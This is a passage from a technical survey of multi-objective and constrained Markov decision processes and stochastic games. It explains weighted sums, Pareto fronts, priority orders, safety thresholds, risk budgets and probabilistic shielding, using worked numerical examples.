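| Payoff | Constraints on one reward | Constraints on several rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest reward (safety) | Polynomial time; memory linear in the query | Time polynomial in the MDP and exponential in the query; exponential memory |
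| Largest reward (reachability) | Polynomial time; memory linear in the query | As above, and PSPACE-hard |
| Liminf reward | Polynomial time; constant memory | Time polynomial in the MDP and exponential in the query; exponential memory |
| Limsup reward | Polynomial time; constant memory | Polynomial time; constant memory |

With several rewards, the amounts of memory given for the smallest reward and the liminf reward are upper bounds. The paper leaves open how the difficulty of these two cases depends on the size of the query.

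The limsup reward is easy to handle because constraints on it never conflict within an end component. As with Muller objectives, the controller can choose uniformly at random among the component's actions, and every reward then almost surely reaches its largest value in the component infinitely often. The controller only has to choose the probability of settling in each maximal end component. To find these probabilities, Randour and colleagues replace each maximal end component with an absorbing state and solve the linear program for absorbing targets. The strategy needs one bit of memory to record whether the controller has decided to settle.

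A query about the sum of rewards until the run reaches a target can require, for example, that a traveller arrive within 30 minutes in half of all cases and within an hour in 95% of them. An algorithm can decide such queries if all rewards are non-negative integers, although the problem is PSPACE-hard even with a single constraint. If several rewards can be positive or negative, no algorithm decides all such queries. For discounted sums, nobody knows whether an exact algorithm exists, so Randour and colleagues give one that is correct except within an arbitrarily small margin around the required values. Queries about long-run averages can require strategies with infinite memory.

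### The same constraints against an opponent

Conjunctions and disjunctions differ even more in two-player stochastic games than in MDPs. In *On Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013) consider constraints on expected total rewards, which include reachability probabilities for absorbing targets. They prove that the first player needs only an MD strategy for a disjunction of these constraints. This is less obvious than in an MDP, because the opponent's strategy can determine which of the constraints holds. Their proof uses a separating hyperplane to combine the constraints into one weighted reward, for which an MD strategy is optimal.

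For a conjunction, the first player may need both randomisation and infinite memory, even if the targets are absorbing and every run ends with probability 1. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the first player must reach each of three targets with probability 1/3. At regular points, the opponent can end the game in a way that exposes any earlier deviation from the correct probabilities. Each choice leaves an imbalance, which the first player must correct by using a slightly different probability in the next choice, and so on indefinitely. Whether a deterministic strategy can win such a game is undecidable. In an MDP with absorbing targets, one distribution over actions per state is enough.

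Graf and colleagues settled much of the case where each objective must hold either almost surely (with probability 1) or with positive probability. They consider reachability and safety objectives. If a formula joins these requirements only with "and", deciding whether the first player can win is PSPACE-complete. The same is true of formulas with both "and" and "or" if the requirements are all almost-sure or all positive-probability. For formulas that mix the two kinds of requirement and use both "and" and "or", the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so probably no polynomial-space algorithm can solve every instance.

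In these mixed cases, there may also be no winning strategy for either player. Suppose the first player chooses between stopping and passing the move to the opponent, who then chooses left or right. The first player wins if the game almost surely ends on the left, or if stopping and ending on the right both have positive probability. If the opponent always goes left, the first player wins by always passing. If the opponent sometimes goes right, the first player wins by sometimes stopping and sometimes passing. Neither plan wins against both kinds of opponent, and every opponent strategy loses to one of the plans.

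An MDP is a stochastic game in which the opponent has no decisions, so the PSPACE algorithms also work for MDPs. The lower bound also holds for MDPs, since Graf and colleagues derive it from the almost-sure reachability problem for MDPs. Mixed formulas, which are harder than conjunctions in games, are no harder than conjunctions in MDPs. Without an opponent, the controller can choose in advance which requirements to satisfy, so an algorithm can decide any Boolean combination of these requirements in polynomial space by trying each choice in turn. For a fixed formula, the graph algorithm of Etessami and colleagues runs in polynomial time in the size of the MDP and does not need the exact transition probabilities.

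The proofs by Graf and colleagues also show that the controller of an MDP needs to randomise only at the start when each requirement must hold either with positive probability or almost surely. If all the requirements need only positive probability, the controller can choose with equal probability among several MD strategies, one for each requirement. If some must hold almost surely, each strategy it chooses from must satisfy all of those and one of the others, which may take memory.

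## Weighted sums, priority orders and corner points

A controller that must meet thresholds on several objectives may need to randomise. If it instead optimises a fixed weighted sum of the objectives, or ranks them by priority, a deterministic strategy is usually enough. Weighted sums also determine the shape of the set of achievable vectors, and so which deterministic strategies the controller has to mix when none of them meets the thresholds alone.

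### Weighted sums

Suppose an MDP has d rewards with the same discount factor λ. Let x₁, …, x_d be a strategy's expected discounted totals from a fixed start state, and let rᵢ(k) be the i-th reward at step k. For any weights w₁, …, w_d,

w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d = E[ Σₖ λᵏ · (w₁r₁(k) + … + w_d r_d(k)) ].

The right-hand side is the expected discounted total of a single reward, so some MD strategy maximises it. Some MD strategy also maximises a weighted sum of the probabilities of reaching absorbing targets, as the previous section showed. A negative weight turns a reward into a cost.

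*Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to travel to a goal. Suppose the goal is five units away and the robot can take at most five steps. A fast step covers two units and causes a breakdown with probability 0.3, while a slow step covers one unit and does so with probability 0.05. A breakdown on the step that reaches the goal does no harm. The operator wants a high probability of reaching the goal and many steps left over when the robot stops. Three MD strategies stand out.

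| Strategy | Expected steps left | Probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fast on the last step only | 1.29 | 0.857 |
| Fast on the first and last steps | 2.635 | 0.665 |
| Always fast | 2.81 | 0.49 |

Suppose the operator maximises the probability plus w times the expected steps left. The robot should then move fast only on the last step when w is below about 0.143, on the first and last steps when w is between about 0.143 and 1, and on every step when w is above 1.

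Maximising a weighted sum can require memory if the targets are not absorbing. Suppose the courier starts at the Depot and maximises the sum of his probabilities of ever visiting North and ever visiting South. Every MD strategy achieves a sum of 1, while alternating between North and South achieves 2.

### Corners and mixtures

There are finitely many MD strategies, so the mixtures of their vectors form a convex polytope C. Every strategy's vector lies in C, by the same separating-hyperplane argument as for the linear program. For any vector outside C, some choice of weights gives it a higher weighted sum than every MD strategy. No strategy can achieve such a vector, because for any weights some MD strategy maximises the weighted sum over all strategies.

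So every corner of the achievable set C is achieved by an MD strategy, and every other achievable vector is a mixture of corners. By Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture of at most d + 1 corners is enough. If the controller only has to do at least as well as x in every component, d corners are enough, because we can raise all components of x by the same amount until the vector reaches the boundary of C. Each face of the boundary has at most d − 1 dimensions, so Carathéodory's theorem gives at most d corners there.

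Verscht and colleagues set a target of about 2.09 steps left and a probability of 0.74. No deterministic strategy for the robot achieves this, but a strategy that makes one random choice at the start does. With probability 0.4 the robot moves fast only on the last step, and otherwise it moves fast on the first and last steps.

*Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves the same bound of d + 1 MD strategies for expected total rewards in absorbing MDPs, where the run ends in finite expected time under every strategy. It also characterises the smallest number of strategies that a mixture needs to achieve a given vector.

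### How neighbouring corners differ

The robot's first two strategies in the table differ only in what they do at the start, and the last two differ only in what they do two units along. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that such single-state differences are typical for discounted rewards. For all transition probabilities and rewards outside a set of measure zero, corners joined by an edge of the Pareto front belong to MD strategies that differ in a single state. The Pareto front consists of the achievable vectors that no strategy can improve in one component without making another worse.

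The reason is easy to see with two rewards if we fix the weight of one and slowly increase the weight w of the other. An optimal MD strategy stays optimal until, in some state, another action becomes equally good. Each tie gives an equation whose only unknown is w, so two states reach a tie at the same w only by coincidence.

This makes it much easier to search for the next corner. An MDP with twenty states and two actions in each has more than a million MD strategies, but only twenty of them differ from a given one in exactly one state.

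*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a counterpart for long-run averages. It also shows that randomising in the one state where two neighbouring strategies differ produces a vector on the edge between them, but the vector's position on that edge need not match the probability used. For example, suppose the courier counts deliveries per step to North and to South separately. Always going north gives (1/3, 0), and always going south and returning gives (0, 1/2). If he tosses a fair coin at every departure, a northern attempt takes 1.5 steps on average and a southern trip takes 2, so he spends 3/7 of his time on the north road and achieves (1/7, 2/7). If he tosses the coin only on the first morning and keeps to the result, he achieves (1/6, 1/4) in expectation, which is a different point on the same edge.

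Another way to find corners is to maximise a series of weighted sums, as *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* does. For the robot, maximising each quantity alone gives the first and last strategies in the table. The line through their vectors corresponds to w ≈ 0.242, and maximising the sum with this weight gives the remaining strategy. The lines joining its vector to the other two correspond to w ≈ 0.143 and w = 1. Maximising with these weights gives no vector beyond either line, so solving five single-objective problems is enough to find the whole front.

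In larger MDPs, the front may have too many corners to list. Berthon and colleagues note that even with two reachability objectives, the number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the MDP. Weighted sums also miss any deterministic strategy whose vector lies below the front, even if no other deterministic strategy beats it.

### When the corners need memory

The argument for MD strategies assumed that all rewards have the same discount factor. Suppose a worker starts in job A, which gives one unit of leisure a day, and can switch for good to job B, which gives one unit of money a day. The discount factor is 3/4 for money and 1/2 for leisure. If he switches after r days, his discounted totals are

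money = 4 · (3/4)ʳ, leisure = 2 − 2 · (1/2)ʳ.

After r days in A, one more day there costs him (3/4)ʳ in money and gains him (1/2)ʳ in leisure. If leisure has weight w and money has weight 1, he should stay as long as w · (2/3)ʳ > 1. For w = 2 he should switch after two days, which gives a weighted sum of 5.25. An MD strategy either switches at once or never switches, and both give 4. The best number of days grows without bound as w grows, so the achievable set has infinitely many corners and no fixed amount of memory is enough for all of them.

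Deterministic strategies still achieve these corners, and this is true far more generally. Main and Randour (2024), in *A Single Dice Roll to Satisfy All Goals*, prove that for any d payoffs whose expectations are finite under every strategy, each achievable vector of expected payoffs can be achieved by mixing at most d + 1 deterministic strategies. The controller can also achieve it by randomising at most d times in any run. The theorem covers all probabilities, discounted rewards and long-run averages, but the deterministic strategies may need memory, even infinite memory.

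The proof again uses hyperplanes. By Kuhn's theorem, following a randomised strategy is equivalent to drawing a deterministic strategy at the start, so its vector x is an average of the vectors of possibly infinitely many deterministic strategies. Suppose x is not a finite mixture of such vectors. The finite mixtures form a convex set that does not contain x, so there are weights, not all zero, for which no finite mixture has a higher weighted sum than x. The drawn strategies have the same weighted sum as x on average, and none has a higher one, so almost all of them have the same weighted sum as x. Their vectors therefore lie in a hyperplane through x, which has d − 1 dimensions.

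We repeat the argument inside this hyperplane. Each round removes one dimension, so after at most d rounds only the point x remains. Some deterministic strategy then has the vector x, which contradicts the assumption.

Main and Randour illustrate the theorem with a commuter. Cycling to work takes 30 minutes. The train takes 10 minutes, but it gets him to work with probability only 1/4. Otherwise he loses 5 minutes and is back at home. He wants to arrive within 40 minutes with probability at least 0.95, and his expected travel time should be at most 27 minutes.

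A deterministic strategy sets the number n of times he tries to take the train before he cycles. The expected time is 25 + 5 · (3/4)ⁿ minutes. After three failed attempts he has lost 15 minutes, so cycling would make him late.

| Strategy | Probability of arriving within 40 minutes | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle at once | 1 | 30 |
| Try the train once, then cycle | 1 | 28.75 |
| Try the train twice, then cycle | 1 | 27.81 |
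| Try the train three times, then cycle | 0.578 | 27.11 |
| Try the train four times, then cycle | 0.684 | 26.58 |
| Always try the train | 0.867 | 25 |

No deterministic strategy meets both requirements, because with more than two attempts the probability of arriving in time is at most 0.867. But he can choose "always try the train" with probability 1/3 and "try twice, then cycle" with probability 2/3. He then arrives in time with probability about 0.956 and needs 26.875 minutes on average. The two strategies are the same for the first two attempts, so he can delay the random choice until both attempts have failed.

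He needs memory as well as the coin. Without memory, he cycles with the same probability q every time he is at home. To keep the expected time at or below 27 minutes, he needs q ≤ 1/7, and then he arrives within 40 minutes with probability below 0.87.

The theorem can fail if an expectation may be infinite. Suppose a saver puts one coin in a jar each day until she opens it. Her payoffs are the probability that she ever opens the jar and the expected number of coins she saves. A deterministic strategy gives (1, n) if she opens it after n days, or (0, ∞) if she never does. But she can also randomize, opening it after 1, 2, 4, 8, … days with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. Each possibility then adds 1/2 to the expected number of coins, so her payoffs are (1, ∞). No finite mixture of deterministic strategies achieves this, because every such mixture either leaves the jar closed with positive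 probability or has a finite expectation. According to *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, finite mixtures can still approximate any such vector as closely as desired.

### Priority orders

A priority order, also called a lexicographic order, ranks the objectives by importance. The controller maximises the first objective, then maximises the second among the strategies that are optimal for the first, and so on. For example, (0.9, 0.1) ranks above (0.8, 1) because the second component only matters when the first components are equal.

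If the achievable set is a polytope, the best vector under a priority order is a corner. Maximising the first component leaves a face of the polytope, maximising the second leaves a face of that face, and so on until one vector remains. A weighted sum can then select the same vector if each weight is small enough compared with the one before. For the robot, any positive weight below 0.143 on the steps left gives priority to reaching the goal.

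When there are infinitely many corners, a priority order can select one that no weighted sum singles out. Suppose the worker can also choose job C at the start, which each day gives him one unit of leisure and costs him a quarter of a unit of money. His discounted totals for money and leisure are (−1, 2) if he stays in C and (0, 2) if he stays in A. The vector (0, 2) is a corner, but it is never the only one with the highest weighted sum. If money has weight 0, the two vectors have equal sums. If money has a positive weight, he does better by eventually switching to B, and if it has a negative weight, he does better by staying in C. Giving priority to leisure and then to money selects (0, 2). Verscht and colleagues, whose method for finding strategies relies on weighted sums, also note that weights cannot single out every corner.

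*Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2023) proves that every priority order of reachability and safety objectives has an optimal deterministic strategy. The strategy only has to remember which reachability objectives the run has already satisfied and which safety objectives it has violated. If all the target sets and unsafe sets are absorbing, an MD strategy is enough. These results also hold in two-player stochastic games, where meeting a list of thresholds can require randomisation and infinite memory.

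### The algorithm for two objectives

*Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the algorithm, which solves one objective at a time and deletes suboptimal actions.

Suppose a boat caught in a storm is trying to reach an island. It can sail straight there, which succeeds with probability 0.7, or head for a cove, which it reaches with probability 0.9. If either attempt fails, the boat sinks. In the cove, the crew has three options.

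- Waiting keeps the boat in the cove.
- Sailing at night takes it to the island with probability 0.8 and otherwise sinks it.
- Sailing by day takes it to the island with probability 0.5 and otherwise back to the mainland, where the trip ends safely.

The crew's first priority is never to sink, and its second is to reach the island.

The algorithm first computes the highest probability of staying safe, which is 1 in the cove and 0.9 at sea. It deletes sailing at night and sailing straight to the island, which is safe with probability 0.7. It then maximises the probability of reaching the island with the remaining actions. The resulting strategy is to shelter in the cove and sail on by day, which stays safe with probability 0.9 and reaches the island with probability 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45.

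Deleting non-maximising actions works after a safety objective because any strategy that uses only maximising actions is optimal for safety. The strategies in the smaller MDP are therefore exactly those the crew should choose from, and the second objective is an ordinary single objective there.

Now suppose that reaching the island has priority over staying safe. From the cove, the highest probability of reaching the island is 0.8, by sailing at night. From the sea, it is 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72, by going through the cove. The algorithm deletes sailing straight to the island and sailing by day. It keeps waiting as an option, because the chance of reaching the island is still 0.8 after a day in the cove. If the algorithm then just maximised safety over the remaining actions, the resulting strategy would be to wait in the cove for ever. The boat would stay safe with probability 0.9 but never reach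 the island.

To prevent this, the algorithm uses a set of states that Chatterjee and colleagues call the final set. With one reachability objective, it consists of the targets and all states from which no target can be reached. Here it contains the island, the mainland and the state in which the boat has sunk. The optimal strategies are those that use only the remaining actions and almost surely enter the final set. The goal is to find the one among these that is most likely to stay safe.

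The algorithm therefore gives each state in the final set a weight equal to the highest probability of staying safe from there, and maximises the expected weight of the state in which the run enters the set. The island and the mainland have weight 1, and sinking has weight 0. Waiting for ever scores 0 because the run never enters the set, while sailing at night scores 0.8. So the crew shelters in the cove and sails on at night, and the probabilities of reaching the island and of staying safe are both 0.72.

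With several reachability objectives of higher priority, the final set contains all their targets and the states where all these objectives have value 0. An objective's value at a state is the best probability of reaching its target that respects the priority order, so the value is 0 if the target can be reached only by sacrificing a more important objective.

### Objectives that need memory

If a run can continue after it reaches a target, the best strategy may satisfy a less important objective first. Suppose a hiker at a junction wants above all to reach a hut, but would also like to see a waterfall. One path leads to the waterfall and back to the junction, and the other leads to the hut, from which there is no way back. The hiker should visit the waterfall first and take the path to the hut when he returns to the junction. A memoryless deterministic strategy can't do both, because it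 takes the same path every time he is at the junction.

To find such strategies, Chatterjee and colleagues treat a visit to any target or unsafe set as the start of a new stage with a shorter list of objectives. They solve the shorter lists first, then solve the full list by treating the target and unsafe sets as absorbing, with the values from the shorter lists as weights. With n objectives, at most 2ⁿ − 1 stages have objectives left to decide, so the strategy needs at most that many memory modes.

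Finding the best vector is PSPACE-hard in general. For a list of reachability objectives in an MDP, the best vector is (1, …, 1) exactly when some strategy visits all the targets with probability 1. As the previous section explained, deciding whether such a strategy exists is PSPACE-complete.

Chatterjee and colleagues also treat priority orders of ω-regular objectives in MDPs. Optimal strategies exist, but they may need randomisation or finite memory. The courier, for example, needs one or the other if his first priority is to visit North infinitely often and his second is to visit South infinitely often.

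Memory or randomisation is needed only inside end components. The algorithm first computes the best vector that a run can attain by staying in an end component, then chooses which end component to head for. This choice is a reachability problem, which an MD strategy solves. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if each objective is a Streett condition, a list of requirements of the form "if the run visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often". An earlier method based on reinforcement learning needed suitably chosen parameters and could not guarantee a correct result. The new algorithm was also often faster in experiments. Berthon and colleagues consider priority orders of reachability objectives when a parity objective must also hold surely.

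### Safety first, then average reward

A priority order can also combine a safety objective with a reward. For example, the controller can first maximise the probability of never leaving the safe set. It then chooses, from the strategies that achieve this maximum, one that maximises the expected long-run average reward given that the run stays safe.

MD strategies suffice here too. As before, we delete every action that does not maximise the probability of staying safe. We also make the unsafe states absorbing, with reward 0. Every strategy in the resulting MDP stays safe with the same probability v(s₀), and a run that leaves the safe set has average reward 0, so if v(s₀) > 0

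E[average reward] = v(s₀) · E[average reward | the run stays safe].

Since v(s₀) is the same for all these strategies, maximising the left-hand side also maximises the conditional expectation. The left-hand side is an ordinary average reward in a finite MDP, so some MD strategy maximises it.

For example, suppose a company's first priority is to avoid bankruptcy. Plan A leads with equal probability to a quiet market, where the company always survives and earns 2 a year, or to a rough one, where it survives with probability 0.6 and earns 10 a year if it does. Plan B leads to a market where it survives with probability 0.8 and earns 5.5 a year if it does. The company survives with probability 0.8 under either plan, so it compares earnings. Counting bankruptcy as 0, plan A earns 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 0.6 · 10 = 4 a year on average and plan B earns 0.8 · 5.5 = 4.4. If the company survives, the averages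 are 4 / 0.8 = 5 and 4.4 / 0.8 = 5.5, so it should choose plan B.

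## Maximising reward subject to a safety threshold

Under a priority order, the controller maximises reward only among the safest strategies. With a safety threshold, it can choose from a larger set, maximising expected reward over all strategies that stay safe with probability at least p.

Suppose the controller makes a single decision between a safe action with reward 1 and a risky action with reward 3. The risky action fails with probability 0.2 but yields its reward even then. For p = 0.9, the only MD strategy that meets the threshold is to take the safe action, which yields 1. Taking the risky action with probability λ yields an expected reward of 1 + 2λ and stays safe with probability 1 − 0.2λ, so λ can be as high as 1/2. At λ = 1/2, the expected reward is 2, twice that of the best MD strategy that meets the threshold.

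No fixed penalty for failure makes the even mixture the only optimal strategy. With a penalty of w, the risky action is worth 3 − 0.2w and the safe action is worth 1. The controller should therefore always take the risk when w is below 10 and never when w is above 10. At w = 10 the two actions are worth the same, so every mixture is optimal, including those that violate the threshold.

### At most one extra action per constraint

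Suppose that unsafe states are absorbing and pay nothing, and that every run ends in finite expected time, in an unsafe state or in some other absorbing state. The linear program for several probability thresholds then needs only a new objective. Its variables y(s, a) are again the expected numbers of times that the run takes a in s, and they satisfy the same flow equations. We maximise

Σₛ Σₐ r(s, a) · y(s, a)

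subject to the constraint that the expected number of entries into unsafe states, which is the probability of failing, is at most 1 − p. For discounted rewards, we multiply the transition probabilities in the flow equations by λ. This has the same effect as ending the run with probability 1 − λ after each step, so the constraint then limits the probability of failing before the run ends.

MR strategies suffice for this problem. The expected counts of any strategy satisfy the flow equations, and the MR strategy we read off from them has the same counts, hence the same reward and probability of failing. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) explains that in the discounted case, the count vectors of all strategies form a convex polytope whose corners belong to MD strategies. For undiscounted total costs, *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov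 Decision Processes under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) proves that, under technical conditions, an optimal solution of the linear program again yields an optimal MR strategy.

The linear program also limits how much the strategy has to randomise. Suppose there are K constraints and n states in which the run can continue. We turn each constraint into an equation by adding a slack variable, which measures how far the constraint is from binding. Together with the n equations for the states, this gives n + K equations. If the program has an optimal solution, it has one with at most n + K positive variables. Every state that the strategy visits needs at least one positive variable y(s, a). If the strategy never visits a state, that state's equation becomes 0 = 0 and we can drop it. This leaves at most K positive variables for additional actions, so the strategy randomises in at most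 K states.

A non-binding constraint has a positive slack variable, which takes up one of these K places, so *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) counts only the binding constraints.

For example, suppose a drone flies two legs and can fly each one low or high. Flying low gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Flying high gives a reward of 3 but crashes the drone with probability 0.2 on the first leg and 0.1 on the second. The drone must survive with probability at least 0.81. The best MD strategy flies high only on the second leg, for a total reward of 4. The linear program has two flow equations and one safety constraint, so it has an optimal solution with at most three positive variables. The optimal strategy flies high with probability 1/2 on the first leg and always flies high on the second. The drone then survives with probability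 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, and the expected reward is 2 + 0.9 · 3 = 4.7.

The linear programming approach goes back at least to *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* (Derman and Klein, 1965), which recommends it for problems with many side constraints because these are hard to treat by dynamic programming. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) proves the bound of K for long-run averages, assuming that every MD strategy produces a Markov chain with a single recurrent class (a set of states that the chain never leaves and keeps revisiting). *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proves it for discounted rewards, even with countably many states. Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard reference for the subject.

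An MR strategy that randomises in only one state may still randomise infinitely often. Feinberg and Shwartz found another optimal strategy that avoids this. It may depend on the step number at first, but from some step on it is an MD strategy, and before then it uses at most K extra actions in total. Suppose a factory earns 1 and emits one unit of smoke in every step at full power, and does neither at low power. With λ = 1/2, its expected discounted emissions must not exceed 1.25. It can run at full power with probability 0.625 at every step. It can also run at full power in the first step, toss a fair coin to choose the power level in the second, and stay at low power from then on, which gives 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 1.25.

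A third option is to draw an MD strategy at the start. Denardo and colleagues prove that K + 1 MD strategies are enough, and that they can be put in an order in which each differs from the next in only one state. To convert an MR strategy that randomises in a single state s, we give the strategy that always takes a in s the weight

(expected number of times the MR strategy takes a in s) / (expected number of visits to s if the controller always takes a there).

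For the climber at the camp, this gives a probability of 1/2 for the west ridge (one attempt per two visits) and 1/2 for the east face (half an attempt per visit), as with the fair coin mentioned earlier.

For long-run averages, memory can sometimes replace randomisation. If the factory's average emissions may be at most 1/2 per step, it can alternate between full and low power. Ross showed that with a single constraint, such a round-robin strategy is always optimal under his assumption. Without the assumption, the controller may need both memory and randomisation. If the factory can never return to full power after leaving it, the best plan is to toss a fair coin at the start and keep to the result. An MR strategy cannot do this, for the same reason as in the example with P₁ and P₂. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* gives an algorithm for this general case. *Resource-Constrained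 Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that if every state is reachable from every other, a mixture of r + 1 MD strategies is enough, where r is the dimension of the space spanned by the binding constraints. Two binding constraints that are multiples of each other therefore count as one.

Randomness in the transitions can sometimes replace randomness in the strategy. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves that MD strategies suffice for a class of constrained problems in which transitions are atomless, meaning that no single next state has positive probability. For instance, if the state includes an exact temperature that affects nothing else, the controller can take the risky action whenever the temperature is above its median, which has the same effect as flipping a fair coin.

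### Two reasons to remember

As with the driver's broken parcel, a run that has left the safe set counts as a failure whatever happens later, so the controller should remember whether this has happened. Suppose one run in ten passes through an unsafe state and then arrives, like all the others, at the decision from the start of this section. With p = 0.9, these runs account for all the permitted failures. A controller with memory takes the risky action in these runs and the safe one in the others, and earns 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 3 = 1.2. A memoryless controller cannot tell the runs apart, so it can never take the risky action and earns 1.

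With p = 0.81, the controller needs memory and randomisation. It takes the risky action with probability 1/2 if the run has been safe so far and with probability 1 otherwise, and earns 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 3 = 2.1, compared with 2 for a memoryless controller. In general, one bit of memory is enough if the constraint and the reward have the same discount or every run ends, because a flag for past violations reduces the problem to the linear program. An operator who wants to avoid reckless behaviour after a violation can instead limit the expected number of visits to unsafe states.

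Memory can also be necessary when unsafe states are absorbing, if the reward is discounted and the probability of staying safe is not. Suppose a machine earns 1 in each step at full speed and 0 at low speed, and each step at full speed destroys it with probability 0.1. Let λ = 1/2, and suppose the machine must survive forever with probability at least 0.9. An MR strategy that uses full speed with any positive probability eventually destroys the machine almost surely, so the only MR strategy that meets the threshold always uses low speed and earns 0. A strategy that uses full speed in the first step and low speed from then on meets the threshold and earns 1.

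If we discount failures in the same way as rewards, an MR strategy also earns 1. It runs at full speed with probability 10/19 in every step, and its discounted probability of failure is 0.1. But it still destroys the machine almost surely, so discounting the constraint removes the need for memory only by changing what the constraint means.

Feinberg and Shwartz (1995), in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, studied rewards and constraints with different discount factors. They proved that some optimal strategy becomes memoryless and deterministic after finitely many steps, and that before then, randomising adds at most as many actions as there are constraints. The strategy "full speed once, then low speed" has the same form.

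### Adding a risk budget to the state

Instead of counting steps, the controller can keep a risk budget b, the highest probability of failing that it still permits itself. The budget starts at 1 − p. When the controller takes action a in state s, it chooses a budget bₜ for each possible next state t such that

Σₜ δ(s, a)(t) · bₜ ≤ b,

where bₜ = 1 if t is unsafe. No budget may be lower than the smallest possible probability of failing from that state. If the controller randomises, the left-hand side is an average over its actions too. The number 1 − b is the guaranteed probability of staying safe that Ohlmann and colleagues store for their nested formulas, and the same martingale argument proves that the guarantee holds.

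If the machine starts with a budget of 0.1, one step at full speed uses all of it. If it starts with 0.15, the budget after surviving that step is (0.15 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.056. The machine can then run at full speed with probability 0.56 in the second step and at low speed from then on, which earns 1.25 in total.

The controller can also shift its budget to where risk adds the most reward. Suppose the next market is good or bad with equal probability. In both markets the safe action gives a reward of 1 and the risky action fails with probability 0.2, but the risky action gives 5 in the good market and 2 in the bad one. With a budget of 0.1, the controller can take the risky action in the good market and the safe action in the bad one, for an expected reward of (5 + 1)/2 = 3 without randomising. If it instead allowed a failure probability of 0.1 in each market, by tossing a fair coin between the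 two actions, its expected reward would be (3 + 1.5)/2 = 2.25.

The earlier paper *Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints* (Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu, 2016) uses a simpler budget. Each action reduces the budget by its probability of failing in the next step, regardless of what happens next. The method deletes every action that could overdraw the budget on some path, then maximises the reward over the remaining actions. The resulting strategy needs no randomisation and always meets the safety threshold, because the probability of failing is at most the largest sum of one-step risks along a path. The method also works when the transition probabilities are known only up to intervals, by using the worst-case risks.

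An example from Dimitrova and colleagues shows that the sum can be much larger than the true probability of failing. On the first route the agent reaches its goal with probability 0.3 and takes no risk. The second route has a risk of 0.05 at the first step, after which half of all runs reach a state with a further risk of 0.1. The third has a risk of 0.05 at each of two steps.

| Route | Probability of reaching the goal | Probability of failing | Largest sum of risks |
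|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.9025 | 0.0975 | 0.1 |

With a limit of 0.1, the method rejects the second route, although that route meets the limit. With a limit of 0.05, it can only choose the first route and reaches the goal with probability 0.3. A strategy that tosses a fair coin to choose between the first and third routes would fail with probability 0.04875 and reach the goal with probability about 0.601.

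The sum of the risks along a path can be infinite. Suppose an agent enters a trap with probability 0.1, where it fails with probability 0.1 at every step. Its overall probability of failure is 0.1, but the risks add up without limit on paths that stay in the trap. Dimitrova and colleagues handle this case by counting states from which failure is certain as failures.

The exact budget avoids these errors, but it is a real number, so even a tiny MDP then has infinitely many states, and each action includes a choice of budget for every possible next state. If the reward and the constraint have the same discount, the linear program finds an optimal MR strategy without budgets. Budgets are useful when the discounts differ, or when the MDP is too large for linear programming and the controller has to learn from experience.

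*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) addresses both difficulties with a shield, a filter that restricts a learning agent to permitted actions. The method first computes an upper bound β(s) on the smallest probability of failing from each state s. It needs an upper bound because an estimate that is too low could let the agent enter a state from which it cannot stay within its budget. The bound must also be inductive, meaning that in every safe state s, at least one action keeps the average of β over the next states at or below β(s). The agent therefore always has a permitted action.

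They prove that every memoryless strategy in the shielded MDP meets the threshold, so the agent is safe enough even before it learns anything. If β is exact, some MD strategy in the shielded MDP is optimal for the original problem. In the original MDP, this strategy uses the budget as its memory and mixes at most two actions at a time, because only one inequality restricts the mixture. If β is only approximate, the reward still approaches the optimum as β improves, provided some strategy fails with probability strictly below the limit. Without that margin, even a slight overestimate of β could make the problem look impossible.

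Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one task the agent had to cross a bridge on a 20 × 20 grid and avoid lava with probability at least 0.99. In another it played a version of Pacman whose safety model had more than 100,000 states, even without the coins. The shielded agent stayed within the safety limit throughout training in every task, and in the grid tasks it earned nearly the maximum reward. Two common methods for constrained learning appeared to learn the constraints but earned less reward. The shielded agent learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly on the bridge, where the direct path was too dangerous. The method also requires the transition probabilities relevant to safety to be known in advance.

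*Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) studies how to maximise the expected total reward before a deadline, subject to a minimum probability that the total reaches a target V. Like the traveller with a limited budget, the controller has to remember the running total as well as the step number, and may also have to randomise. If rewards are integers, the algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the largest reward, but not in its number of digits.

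Xu and Mannor also show that the problem is NP-hard, by a reduction from the knapsack problem. Taking item i earns its value vᵢ and avoids a ruinous loss with probability 2^(−wᵢ), where wᵢ is its weight. The total reward is then at least V with probability at least 2^(−W) exactly when the chosen items have total value at least V and total weight at most W. This difficulty does not arise with a constraint on the probability of staying safe, because the controller can randomise between a packing that is too heavy and a lighter one.

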